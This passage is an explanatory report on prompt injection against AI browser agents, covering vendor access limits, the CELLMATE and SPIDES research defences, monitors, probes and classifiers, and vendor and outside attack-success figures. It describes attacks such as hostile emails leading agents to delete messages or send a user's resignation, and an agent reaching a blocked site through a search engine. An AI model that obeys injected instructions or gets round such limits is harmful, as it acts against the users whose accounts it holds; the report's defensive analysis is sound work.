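Some agents also keep their own memory or files between tasks. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attack could survive there. They gave an agent an adversarial request, deleted the conversation but kept the agent's stored memory and files, then made an innocent request in a new conversation. Across 486 test cases and five models, the earlier attack changed the later result about 42% of the time. Attacks succeeded most often at planting false facts (74%) and less often at changing the agent's actions (36%). The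 agent worked with files, email and other tools, so these percentages may not apply to browser agents. But they show that an attack stored in an agent's memory can still affect later tasks, even if the browser starts empty.

False information can get into an agent's memory without any hidden instructions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe a phishing site that imitates the user's bank and lists a false phone number. The agent may recognise the site as fake at the time. But when the user asks for the bank's number weeks later, the agent may find the false one in its chat history and no longer know where it came from. Neither using a cloud browser nor clearing its cookies prevents this.

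## Ways to limit an agent inside a logged-in browser

Vendors have built several partial limits that fall between giving an agent no logins and letting it use every open account. Some withhold logins or restrict the agent to certain websites. Others let it into an account but make it stop before particular actions.

Prompt injection works by deceiving the model, so how well a limit holds depends on whether the browser, the model or the user enforces it. A deceived model still can't open a site that the browser blocks. But if the vendor has only trained the model to ask before sending an email, the text that deceives the model may also keep it from asking. Limits that rely on the user can fail too, for instance when someone approves a request without reading it.

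| Limit | Who decides | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Logged-out mode or a separate profile | The user or the vendor | The browser |
| Site approval and blocked sites | The user, an administrator, the vendor or a second model | The vendor's software or the browser |
| Confirmation of consequential actions | The user | Mostly the model, which has to recognise that an action needs confirmation |
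| Watch mode | The vendor, which chooses the sensitive sites | The vendor's software and the user who watches |
| Filling in passwords out of the model's sight | The user | Separate software |

### Logged-out mode and separate profiles

The day after Atlas came out, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, recommended using the browser's logged-out mode, in which the agent worked without the user's existing logins, whenever a task required no action in the user's accounts. He recommended logged-in mode mainly for narrowly defined actions on "very trusted sites". For example, asking the agent to add ingredients to a shopping cart was generally safer than asking it to review the user's emails and do whatever was needed. Willison (2025) quotes this advice in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*.

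Trust in a site is a difficult test to apply to email. A person may trust Gmail completely and still receive messages from strangers, and an attacker would put instructions in those messages. Four months later, OpenAI encouraged the kind of use Stuckey had warned about by making Atlas's agent more persistent at extracting action items from hundreds of emails.

Willison called logged-out mode "very smart" but objected that logged-in mode left security decisions to users, which he considered an unfair burden on almost anyone. According to OpenAI, Atlas also had a switch in the address bar that stopped ChatGPT from seeing a particular site, but this too relied on the user to think of using it.

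The privacy-focused browser Brave makes this decision for the user. When someone turns on its AI browsing feature, Brave creates a new profile for the agent, without the cookies or logins from the main one. The browser enforces the separation, so it still holds if an attacker deceives the model. By May 2026, the feature was available for early testing in all of Brave's release channels, but users had to switch it on in the experimental settings.

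According to the Brave help page, the profile's data persists after the window closes, so if people sign in to accounts there, logins can build up much as they do in a cloud browser. Brave's suggested tasks, such as comparing prices, checking facts and looking for discount codes, mostly need no login.

### Choosing which sites the agent may use

A vendor can leave the user's logins in place and limit where the agent goes. By default, OpenAI's cloud browser asks the user about each new website. With "auto approve", ChatGPT reviews the address and asks only if it seems unsafe. A third setting, which OpenAI advises against, allows every site. Users can also allow or block individual sites, and these choices override the general setting.

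Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a similar choice between approving one action and always allowing actions on a site. If users choose manual approval for a task, Claude first proposes a plan that lists the websites it would use, and it needs further permission to use others. Administrators can restrict Claude to approved sites or block specific ones, regardless of what an employee has allowed.

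In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic blocked financial sites altogether. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude now asks for permission before opening them, so access now depends on the user's approval. Anthropic still strongly advises against using Claude to manage financial accounts. Sites with adult or pirated content remain blocked.

Anthropic sets much stricter defaults for organisations that handle health data under the US privacy law HIPAA. The extension is off, and even after an account owner turns it on, Claude can't open any site until the owner allows specific ones or changes the policy.

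Brave decided against asking users to approve each site. It argues that repeated prompts with little context teach people to ignore warnings, and that prompts should be saved for actions that a second model has flagged as risky. Brave presents this as a lesson from developing its browser and doesn't publish a comparison. It still blocks the agent from a few kinds of page outright, including the browser's own settings pages, sites without an encrypted connection and sites on a list of known threats.

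Google also tried to avoid asking the user about every site. In December 2025, Parker described a design for Chrome called Agent Origin Sets, which divides websites into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. For each task, a gating function chooses the relevant sites. The function receives no web content, so an attacker can't influence it directly by planting text on a page. Chrome also doesn't show the model embedded advertisements from sites the agent may not read.

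An agent can leak data by reading a page or opening a web address, since it could put private information in the address. Chrome therefore lets the agent open an address written by the model only if that address is known and public. But the first version had no separate list of read-only sites. Parker explained that Google would first need to see how the limits affected people's tasks to get the balance right.

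Site limits best protect accounts unrelated to the task. In the electricity bill example, they could keep a deceived agent away from the user's bank. But the list of allowed sites would have to include the mailbox and the utility's website, so the agent could still forward the tax documents.

### A broad permission with narrower settings

Chrome's permission prompt for the Codex extension can cover more than reading and changing data on all websites. According to OpenAI, it can also include Chrome's debugging tool, bookmarks, downloads and communication with other programs on the computer. OpenAI then narrows this access with its own settings:

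- When Codex asks to use a new website, the user can allow it for one chat, allow it permanently or refuse.
- Codex asks each time it wants to consult the browsing history, and users can't approve this permanently.
- Users can keep a list of sites that Codex may not use.

Chrome has already granted the extension the broader permission, so only OpenAI's software can stop it from reading a bank's page. If that software works as intended, a deceived model still can't get past a blocked site, but a flaw in the extension could expose everything Chrome has allowed it to reach. Users can also remove one layer of protection by turning on a setting, which OpenAI labels "Elevated Risk", that lets Codex use any website without asking.

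OpenAI's Chrome extension can't upload a file from the user's computer until the user allows it to access file URLs in Chrome's settings. OpenAI's software can't grant itself that permission.

### Confirmations and watch mode

Confirmations leave the agent signed in but require the user to approve important steps. In OpenAI's cloud browser, the user must still confirm these steps on websites they have already approved. This limit depends on the agent recognising which steps are important. In OpenAI's tests, its earlier agents asked for confirmation in only about nine out of ten cases that called for it.

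Claude has three modes. With manual approval, the user reviews Claude's plan and some later steps. With automatic approval, a safety check screens each action, and Claude goes back to asking about each step if the check keeps blocking actions. This is the default in the side panel for Claude's Cowork product. In the third mode, Claude acts without asking and without automatic checks.

The Anthropic guide isn't entirely consistent about that third mode, in which the user chooses to skip all approvals. It also lists actions for which Claude needs explicit permission in every mode, such as entering sensitive information or granting authorisations. Requiring permission for authorisations would cover the attack in Hossen's experiment, in which agents approved an outside program's request for access. Anyone relying on this protection would need to know whether it still applies in the third mode.

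Anthropic also prohibits some actions regardless of the user's permissions, including purchases, permanent deletions and "completing instructions from emails or web content". The last of these describes successful prompt injection, and enforcing the ban still requires the model or the software around it to distinguish an attacker's instructions from the user's.

Stuckey said Atlas's watch mode would pause the agent if the user left the tab of a sensitive site. When Willison tried it on GitHub and an online bank, the agent carried on after he switched to another application. He may have left the tab active inside Atlas, so this doesn't prove that the feature was broken, but it shows that the agent could keep working on a banking site while the user was looking at something else.

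It is also hard to delegate a task to an agent while supervising it constantly. OpenAI's cloud browser can keep working while the user's computer is off, and OpenAI describes no watch mode for it.

### Keeping the password from the model

Signing in through the form that OpenAI added to the cloud browser in August 2026 takes these steps:

1. The agent reaches a supported sign-in page and pauses.
2. A second model checks the request, and where the login details would go, for signs of phishing.
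3. The user sees the website's address and a preview of the form, and can inspect the live page.
4. The user enters the username and password, along with a security code if the site requires one.
5. The form sends these details directly to the remote browser. The agent's model can't see them, and ChatGPT doesn't store them.
6. The agent continues in the signed-in session, which outlasts the task.

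A month earlier, the password manager 1Password had introduced a different method for Claude. *1Password for Claude* (Cohen and Culea, 2026) presented it as an alternative to giving an agent the password or stopping to do the task yourself. It works on Macs and requires the Claude and 1Password desktop apps and both companies' browser extensions.

Before Claude can request a login, 1Password verifies that the app making the request really comes from Anthropic, and the user agrees to connect the two programs. After that, 1Password handles each login in these steps:

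1. Claude describes what it needs, such as signing in to a particular site.
2. 1Password treats the description as an untrusted claim and uses it only to find matching logins and to show the user what Claude is asking for.
3. The user approves the suggested login, chooses another or refuses. According to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*, the user confirms the choice with a fingerprint or other biometric check.
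4. The desktop app sends the login to 1Password's browser extension in encrypted form.
5. Claude stops reading the page while the extension fills in the form and submits it.
6. If the submission fails, the extension clears the form before Claude can look at the page again.

The 1Password extension fills in a password only on a website that matches the one saved with it. This is a firmer defence against phishing than a model's judgement of whether a page looks suspicious. The extension also hides its buttons while an agent controls the tab, so the agent can't click through them to other passwords. It discards an approved login when the task ends, the browser closes or nine hours pass, whichever comes first.

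Both methods protect the password but not the session it opens. 1Password states in its list of accepted risks that its guarantees don't cover what the agent does after signing in. When Anthropic and 1Password say that Claude's access ends with the task, they mean its access to the stored login. 1Password doesn't describe any step that signs the user out of the website, so the session would normally stay open in Chrome, where a later task could use it.

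Hiding the password still helps, because an attacker who controls the agent can't try it on other sites or use it to sign in again after the session ends. Some websites also ask for the password again before a sensitive change, and an agent without it would have to involve the user.

1Password's examples also go further than Anthropic's safety advice. Cohen and Culea suggest that Claude could complete a purchase or check a small business's Stripe payment account for unusual activity. Anthropic prohibits purchases and advises against managing financial accounts through the extension.

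### CELLMATE checks each request

Researchers have tried to limit what an agent can do inside an account without relying on the model to behave well. In December 2025, Meng and colleagues introduced CELLMATE, which restricts the requests that the browser sends to websites. They had found that restrictions on the agent's individual actions were too easy to get around. When they stopped an agent from opening Hacker News directly, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked on the result.

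A request has a more stable meaning than a click. For example, one type of request to Amazon shows the shopping cart and another places an order. CELLMATE uses this in four steps:

1. A website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", a list that gives each important request a name, such as "PlaceOrder".
2. The developers or another trusted party write policies that allow an action, forbid it or set a condition, such as a maximum price.
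3. A language model reads the user's task and the available policies, but no web content, and selects the smallest set of permissions the task needs. The user then confirms them.
4. A browser extension checks every request from the agent's session and blocks those that the policies don't allow.

A policy that caps each order at $50 would still let an agent place two $49 orders, so CELLMATE can also count requests and allow only one.

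To test the system, the researchers set up two harmless tasks on GitLab, another site for managing code: commenting on an issue and upvoting it. They then ran 12 scripts that attempted attacks such as deleting projects and creating access tokens. The scripts acted directly in the browser, as if an attacker had complete control of the agent, and CELLMATE blocked all 12.

This is good evidence that the extension enforces its rules, but the researchers chose attacks that the rules forbade. CELLMATE can't stop an agent from misusing a permitted action. For example, an agent allowed to comment on an issue could post private information there.

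CELLMATE added little delay. A series of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 seconds with a list of 100 requests and 16.02 seconds with a list of 300, an increase of 7% to 15%. The language model usually takes much longer than that to choose its actions.

The effect on completed tasks is less clear, because Meng and colleagues didn't run a broad test of agents using the system. They did test how accurately three models selected policies, and the models were right at least 94% of the time for shopping, travel and software sites. In one mistake, a model confused a wish list with a shopping cart, which would have prevented the agent from finishing the task. CELLMATE also rejects requests that don't name a website, so a user who asks it to buy a coffee maker has to specify the shop.

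### SPIDES follows the information

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) tried to close the gap that CELLMATE leaves for permitted actions. The system tracks whether a stranger's text could have influenced an action and whether private data is about to reach a site that shouldn't have it.

SPIDES relies on websites to label parts of their pages. A shop, for example, would mark its own product descriptions as trusted and its customers' reviews as untrusted. It would also mark a saved card number as private and list the sites allowed to receive it. The program that runs the agent replaces untrusted and private text with placeholders before the model sees the page. The agent can send a placeholder to a separate model that has no tools, or request the text itself.

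If the agent reads the hidden text, the program tightens the restrictions on everything it does next. It keeps a record of whether the agent has seen untrusted text, and of the set R of parties allowed to receive what the agent knows. When the agent reads a piece of text with its own set of permitted readers, the program updates the record:

new R = old R ∩ permitted readers of the text

Before an action, the program applies one or both of these tests:

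- **Trusted action:** neither the agent's record nor the information it is about to use contains untrusted text.
- **Permitted flow:** the destination website is among the permitted readers of everything the agent knows and everything it is about to send.

SPIDES requires the agent to pass the trusted-action test before it follows a link, clicks or submits a form on a site where the user may have an account. Filling in a form without submitting it needs to pass only one of the two tests, and so does any action on other sites. If an action fails, SPIDES asks the user.

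In the electricity example, the hostile email would reach the agent as a placeholder. If the agent chose to read it, the user would have to approve every later click in the mailbox or on the utility's site. This would prevent the agent from forwarding tax documents on its own, but also from submitting the payment.

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES with five models on 28 artificial websites, using 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. Fifty of the attacks used malicious instructions. Whenever these instructions reached the main model, the researchers replaced its next steps with actions chosen to achieve the attacker's goal. The other six attacks falsified information that the agent needed for its task. SPIDES stopped every attack with all five models.

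For comparison, the researchers tested Wang and colleagues' origin check, which compares where data came from with where it is going. Between 53% and 73% of the attacks succeeded against it. Many took place within a single website or made the agent act without moving data between sites, which the check doesn't cover.

The drop in completed tasks varied by model. The percentages below combine the paper's separate results for tasks that depended on hidden data and tasks that did not.

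| Model | Tasks completed without a defence | Tasks completed with SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% |

Claude Opus 5.5 did better with SPIDES partly because SPIDES hid login details and phishing messages from the main model. This material triggered safety filters that caused refusals on some tasks, and hiding it avoided some of those refusals.

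SPIDES also roughly doubled the estimated cost of running the models, to between $0.37 and $1.42 per task. It required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. The researchers assumed an ideal user who always recognised an unsafe request, but Brave's objection to frequent prompts applies here. If people approve requests out of habit, some attacks will get through.

The perfect result also depended on correct labels. The researchers labelled the test websites themselves, whereas real sites would have to label pages that change constantly. SPIDES can't always tell recipients on the same website apart, so a site that is allowed to receive private information could show it to the wrong person.

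### Which ideas have reached products

Chrome's Agent Origin Sets are the closest shipped equivalent to CELLMATE. Both limit the agent to what a task requires, and both keep web content away from the component that sets the limits. Google announced its design the same month CELLMATE appeared, so it probably didn't take the idea from CELLMATE. Meng and colleagues consider Google's version coarse because it distinguishes only between reading a site and acting on it. An agent allowed to act in a mailbox could therefore archive or delete messages, whereas CELLMATE could allow archiving but forbid deleting.

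Google and Brave have also adopted part of the research on separating models from untrusted text. Parker credits earlier work of this kind as a partial inspiration for Chrome's User Alignment Critic, a second model that can veto the agent's actions. The critic sees a description of each proposed action but no web content. Brave's checker reads the user's request and the agent's response. In both browsers, the model that plans the actions still reads the untrusted page, whereas SPIDES withholds the page's text from that model unless the agent asks to see it. Brave warns that a malicious page could shape the agent's response so that it deceives the checker too.

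According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, websites can offer ChatGPT tools that work in the user's signed-in session, such as one that updates a shopping cart. These tools resemble CELLMATE's list of named actions, but they give the agent more ways to act, while CELLMATE uses its list to restrict the agent. OpenAI warns that site tools may expose functions that the page itself doesn't offer, with new risks of prompt injection and data theft.

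None of the vendors discussed here documents a product that uses SPIDES's labels for parts of a page. Google could build its limits into Chrome on its own, but CELLMATE and SPIDES both need websites to cooperate. Meng and colleagues expect cooperation from developers, who already publish similar security information for browsers. They also note that it took about two decades for most websites to adopt encrypted connections.

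## Attack tests run by the vendors

Site lists, confirmations and watch mode matter less if the agent rarely follows an attacker's instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested their agents by planting hostile instructions in test pages and emails. The attack success rate is the share of these attacks that made the agent do what the attacker wanted. Anthropic's published rate for its Chrome agent fell from 11.2% in August 2025 to between 0% and 0.3% a year later. But Anthropic changed the test during that time, and a model and safeguards that it rated at 1.4% in November 2025 later failed against 16.7% of a newer set of attacks.

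### Adversarial training, probes and action classifiers

The vendors were mostly testing three defences, which act at different points in the agent's loop.

In its adversarial training, Anthropic plants injections in simulated web pages and rewards the model when it recognises them and refuses to comply. When a new attack succeeds, the company adds it to a library for training later models.

A probe is a small detector trained to find signs of an attack in the intermediate numbers a language model produces as it processes text. In Claude in Chrome, probes screen the content of pages and emails before the agent acts on it. If a probe finds such signs, the task continues, but Claude gets a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if needed, to check with the user.

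Before Claude opens a new website or types into a page, an action classifier compares that step with the user's original request and blocks it if the two don't match. Anthropic calls the combination of probes and classifier "auto mode".

Anthropic argues in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that an attack has to defeat the probes and the classifier independently. If their failures were independent, probes that missed 10% of attacks and a classifier that missed 5% would together miss only 0.5%, which is close to the best case. But an attack that looks like a normal part of the task could get past both, such as a forged electricity bill with the attacker's account number on it, sent to a user who has asked the agent to pay the bill.

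### OpenAI's figures for Operator

Before releasing Operator in January 2025, OpenAI tested it on 31 attack scenarios that had worked against earlier versions of the model. The attacks succeeded in 62% of scenarios with no defences, 47% with warnings in the model's instructions, and 23%, or about seven scenarios, with the final model. OpenAI reviewed these by hand and considered only one truly concerning.

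OpenAI had picked the scenarios because they had worked before, so 23% may overstate how often an ordinary attack would have succeeded against Operator. For the same reason, the test couldn't show how the model would respond to an attack nobody had tried yet.

OpenAI also ran a monitor that watched the screen for likely injections and paused the agent when it detected one. The monitor caught 76 of 77 attempts collected from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It raised a false alarm on 46 of 13,704 normal screens, or about one in 300. An agent looks at a new screen after every click, so if the false alarms were spread evenly, they would interrupt about 15% of 50-screen tasks.

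The monitor had caught only 79% of attempts until OpenAI updated it, within a day, in response to what one red-teaming session had found. So the final 99% probably includes attacks that OpenAI had just adjusted the monitor to catch.

In May 2025 the o3-based Operator scored 20% on the same test, an improvement of about one scenario. OpenAI left the monitor unchanged and called it the primary layer of defence, so it was relying more on a program that stopped the agent than on the model's own judgement.

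### Anthropic's results, August 2025 to August 2026

For the pilot of its Chrome extension, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its safety measures and 11.2% with them. In one test before the new defences were added, an email posing as a message from the user's employer asked for emails to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without checking with the user. Anthropic ran these tests in autonomous mode, so the results don't measure how many attacks a user might have stopped when asked to confirm an action.

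A separate set of tests covered four kinds of browser-specific attack, such as instructions in hidden form fields or tab titles. The success rate of these attacks fell from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic had developed defences specifically for them, so the result shows that the defences worked but is little evidence of how well they would stop other attacks.

In November 2025 Anthropic introduced an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work, making 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic compared the pilot's safeguards with new ones on four models.

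| Model | No safeguards | Pilot's safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the safeguards. They cut Sonnet 4.5's attack success rate from 10.8% to 1.9%, and switching to the more resistant Opus 4.5 lowered it only slightly further, to 1.4%. The table also shows how quickly a defence can become less effective. Anthropic's safety measures had halved the success rate in the August test, but against the new attacker, the pilot's safeguards reduced it by less than a quarter on each of the four models.

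Anthropic wrote that a rate of 1% was still a "meaningful risk". It also said that the improvements had influenced its decision to open the extension to all Max subscribers, a connection missing from its release notes.

Later models did so well against the automated attacker that Anthropic needed a harder test. Professional red-teamers developed new attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic selected 129 web environments that it had kept out of its models' training. The test allowed ten attempts per attack. Anthropic published the results in May 2026 in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, and at least one attempt worked in 81 of the 129 environments. Safeguards reduced these figures to 0.5% of attempts and five environments.

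Results in the same round depended heavily on the model. With safeguards on, 23.6% of attempts still succeeded against Sonnet 4.6, an earlier model, and at least one succeeded in nearly half of the environments.

In July, Anthropic reran the test with auto mode. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.7% of attempts without safeguards and in none with them. The rate for Opus 4.8 fell to 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts. Anthropic's help page now gives a rate of "less than 0.08%" for Opus 4.8, apparently based on that one success.

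A more capable model isn't necessarily more resistant to attacks. Without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5, about eight times the rate for Opus 5, although Anthropic considers Opus 5 no more capable overall. The rate for Sonnet 5 was under 1%.

Anthropic published another round in August 2026, when it made the extension generally available. The percentages cover only attacks that reached the model.

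| Model | No added safeguards | Probes of November 2025 | Probes and action classifier of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% | Not reported |
| Opus 5 | 3.8% | Not reported | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Not reported | Not reported | 0.3% |

Anthropic reviewed the successful attacks on Fable 5 and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 also scored 0% with the full safeguards.

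The difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is odd, because Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model. It may be because Fable 5 passes some requests to Opus 4.8. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that in the attack tests of the later Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. The difference could also be due to chance, since 0.3% would be only about four successes if Anthropic again made about 1,290 attempts.

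### Why the rates don't form one curve

It is tempting to plot 11.2%, 1.4%, 0.5% and 0.3% as a steady decline, but almost everything about the test changed along the way.

| Round | Attacks | Who or what judged success | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Not described | Test cases |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | The model Claude Haiku 4.5 | Attacks the model encountered |
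| May 2026 | Red-teamers' attacks, 10 attempts in each of 129 environments | A program in each environment | Attacks the model viewed |
| July 2026 | Red-teamers' attacks, in environments where the model always views them | A program in each environment | All attempts |
| August 2026 | Red-teamers' attacks | Not described, though people reviewed the successes | Attacks that reached the model |

An agent that gets lost on a website may never see the hostile text. If Anthropic counted such cases as failed attacks, an agent that navigates badly would look safe. Counting only the attacks that the model saw avoids this, but it also means that the models aren't all scored on the same attacks.

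The results also depend on the grader. Anthropic acknowledged in November 2025 that its grader, Haiku 4.5, sometimes counted a failed attack as a success. Haiku was no longer available as a grader when Anthropic reran the test in August 2026, so it used a more capable system with fewer false positives. No attack succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without probes or classifiers, and Anthropic retired the test. The stricter grading may explain some of the fall to zero, but probably not much.

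The results for Opus 4.5 show most clearly how much the choice of attacks matters. With the November 2025 safeguards, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 1.4% that month and 16.7% in August 2026, about twelve times as high. The August test used extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts, unlike the November test. That could explain part of the increase, because thinking raised Opus 4.8's rate in the browser test from 17.8% to 31.5%. But the main reason was probably that professional red-teamers had found better attacks. In November the safeguards stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.5, but against the new attacks, the probes stopped about one in twenty.

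Comparisons within one round of testing are more reliable. In the August 2026 round, the best protection available in November 2025 let through 16.7% of attacks, while the current safeguards let through none against Opus 5. Customers got a much safer product within nine months, at least against the attacks in that round.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* went further than the July result supports. The zero applies only with auto mode on, and it comes from 129 scenarios. That is too few to rule out a weakness in roughly one in 40 similar scenarios, because if 2.3% were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty. This estimate doesn't account for new kinds of attack.

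### What a small rate means over many attempts

Suppose each attack succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, like rolls of a die. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Here (1 − p)^n is the chance that all of them fail. For the pilot's rate and the August 2026 rate for Fable 5, the formula gives these results:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
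|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | 69.5% | More than 99.9% | Practically 100% |
| 0.3% | 3.0% | 26.0% | 95.0% |

The attempts in the table are hostile messages or pages that the agent reads, and most pages contain no attack. A user who encountered 20 attacks a year would take five years to reach 100. At the pilot's attack success rate, even ten attacks would probably have been enough for one to succeed.

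Anthropic's results show that real attempts aren't independent. Without safeguards, about 48 of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If each attempt had had the same independent chance, about 31% of the scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 11 of the 129 (8.5%) did. All the successes came from those 11 scenarios, where the attack worked more than four times in ten. An attack that has failed several times will usually fail again, so the formula exaggerates the danger of seeing the same hostile text repeatedly.

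Tests in which the agent controls a whole computer screen support the same conclusion. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The measured chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, although independent attempts at the single-attempt rate would almost certainly produce one. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

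An attacker who keeps trying can still get past safeguards that lower the success rate of a single attempt. In the same kind of test, safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 7.1% to 5.1% per attempt. Within 200 attempts, however, the attacker succeeded in eight of 14 test cases with safeguards and seven without them. Anthropic treats that difference as noise.

The formula can also understate the risk. An attacker can learn from each failure and change the text, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. Once a text works, the attacker can put it on a popular page, where it may work on every agent that reads it. Many attacks may therefore harm nobody while a few harm many people at once, so a 0.3% rate doesn't mean that three in every thousand users who encounter an attack will be harmed.

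Anthropic argues that its tests give attackers an unrealistic advantage by letting them optimise against the exact scenario and try many times. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the user has set up the agent, and repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. This is a fair reason to expect attacks to succeed less often in practice, but it applies less well to widely used products, since an attacker can buy a subscription and practise privately.

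### Atlas, and the vendors without a browser rate

OpenAI took a different approach with Atlas. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published two months after the browser's release, explains how the company trained a language model to find attacks. This automated attacker learned by reinforcement, meaning that OpenAI rewarded it when an attack worked. It prepared each attack in a loop:

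1. The attacker writes a possible injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator works out what the browser agent would do after reading it.
3. The attacker receives a full record of the agent's actions and reasoning.
4. It revises the text and tries again, several times if necessary, before choosing a final version.

OpenAI's attacker could see the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders, so it had an advantage over real attackers. It found attacks that led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, including strategies that OpenAI's human red-teamers had missed. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a hostile email in the inbox led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

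OpenAI then trained the agent's model against the new attacks and delivered the update to every Atlas user. Until then, people had been using an agent vulnerable to at least one class of attack that OpenAI's earlier testing hadn't found. The company wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. It also kept recommending logged-out mode for tasks that needed no account, so it evidently still considered limits on access necessary after the training.

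The December account shows that OpenAI was looking hard for attacks and fixing some of them. But it gives no attack success rate from before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much safer Atlas became.

Other companies published even less that applies to browser agents. VentureBeat compared the disclosures of four developers in June 2026:

- OpenAI gave one result for GPT-5.5, a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks through connectors. The previous model had scored 0.998. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%.
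- Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant to prompt injection but gave no number.
- Meta reported that its protective software cut attack success from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public set of tasks. It was measuring the software, not a browser product.
- Anthropic was the only one with a rate for browser use.

VentureBeat didn't cover Perplexity, but the 2025 AI Agent Index had found no published safety tests of Comet.

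Anthropic published figures for its competitors' models in July 2026. They come from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with British and US government institutes and several AI developers. It contains 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios involving software tools, coding and control of a computer screen. An attacker given 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model in the comparison. Two other GPT-5.6 variants were more vulnerable, at 30.4% and 43.9%.

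Anthropic had an obvious interest in publishing a comparison in which its own model did best, but it ran the Claude models without their extra safeguards, while the competitors' public services may have included some. The results suggest a large difference between the models. They don't provide the missing rate for Atlas, Comet or Chrome, because the makers of those products add their own protections.

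### The rate each vendor had when it released its agent

The next table sets these results beside the release dates.

| Date | Release | Attack success rate published by the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2025 | Operator, for Pro subscribers | 23% on known scenarios, not counting the monitor |
| 23 May 2025 | Operator with o3 | 20% on the same scenarios |
| July to October 2025 | Comet, from the most expensive plan to a free download | None |
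| 26 August 2025 | Claude for Chrome, for 1,000 testers | 11.2% |
| 21 October 2025 | Atlas | None in OpenAI's December account |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude for Chrome, for all Max subscribers | 1.4% to 2.4%, depending on the model |
| 18 December 2025 | Claude for Chrome, for every paid plan | The November rates |
| January 2026 | Auto browse in Chrome | None that VentureBeat could find by June 2026 |
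| August 2026 | Claude in Chrome, generally available | 0% for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, 0.3% for Fable 5 |

Anthropic's releases fit a pattern in which a vendor widens access as it comes to trust its defences. It began with few users and a high attack success rate, and had much lower rates by the time it admitted everyone on a Max plan. The expected number of successful attacks may still have risen, though. The success rate fell about eightfold between August and November, but access had already grown tenfold by mid-September, before Anthropic published any lower rate.

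When Anthropic opened the extension to every paid plan in December 2025, it also accepted a risk that it couldn't yet measure. The lowest attack success rate it had published was 1.4%. Nobody outside the company could have known then that professional red-teamers would later defeat the same model and safeguards one time in six. This doesn't show that Anthropic was careless, because the attacks may not have existed yet. But a rate measured at release is closer to a lower limit on the danger from a skilled attacker than to a forecast.

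OpenAI's record looks more like accepting a known danger and adding other protections. It let Operator into signed-in mailboxes when the model still fell for nearly a quarter of the test scenarios, and relied on the monitor, confirmations and watch mode to catch the attacks the model missed. With Atlas, it warned users that attacks could succeed but published no success rate, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI thought the agent was resistant enough for people's everyday logins or released it for other reasons.

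Anthropic's announcement promotes Claude in Chrome for internal dashboards, but even in August 2026 its help page strongly advised against using the tool on work accounts with sensitive company data, which many dashboards contain. The help page also told users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does in the browser.

The pilot's 11.2% figure does not account for the confirmations that ordinary testers had to give, while the 0.3% figure for Fable 5 includes the effect of the classifier that later took over most approvals. After that change, people had fewer chances to stop an attack that got past the classifier.

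## Attack tests run by outside researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic chose the attacks for their own tests and decided which results to publish. Outside researchers have attacked the same products and several others whose makers publish no results. A few ran the same checks on many browsers and reported both what worked and what failed. Most demonstrated a single attack that succeeded against one or more products.

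A single successful attack shows that a harm is possible, but not how often it happens, because researchers seldom report how many attempts failed and have little reason to publish an attack that never worked.

### The University of Washington's study of seven browsers

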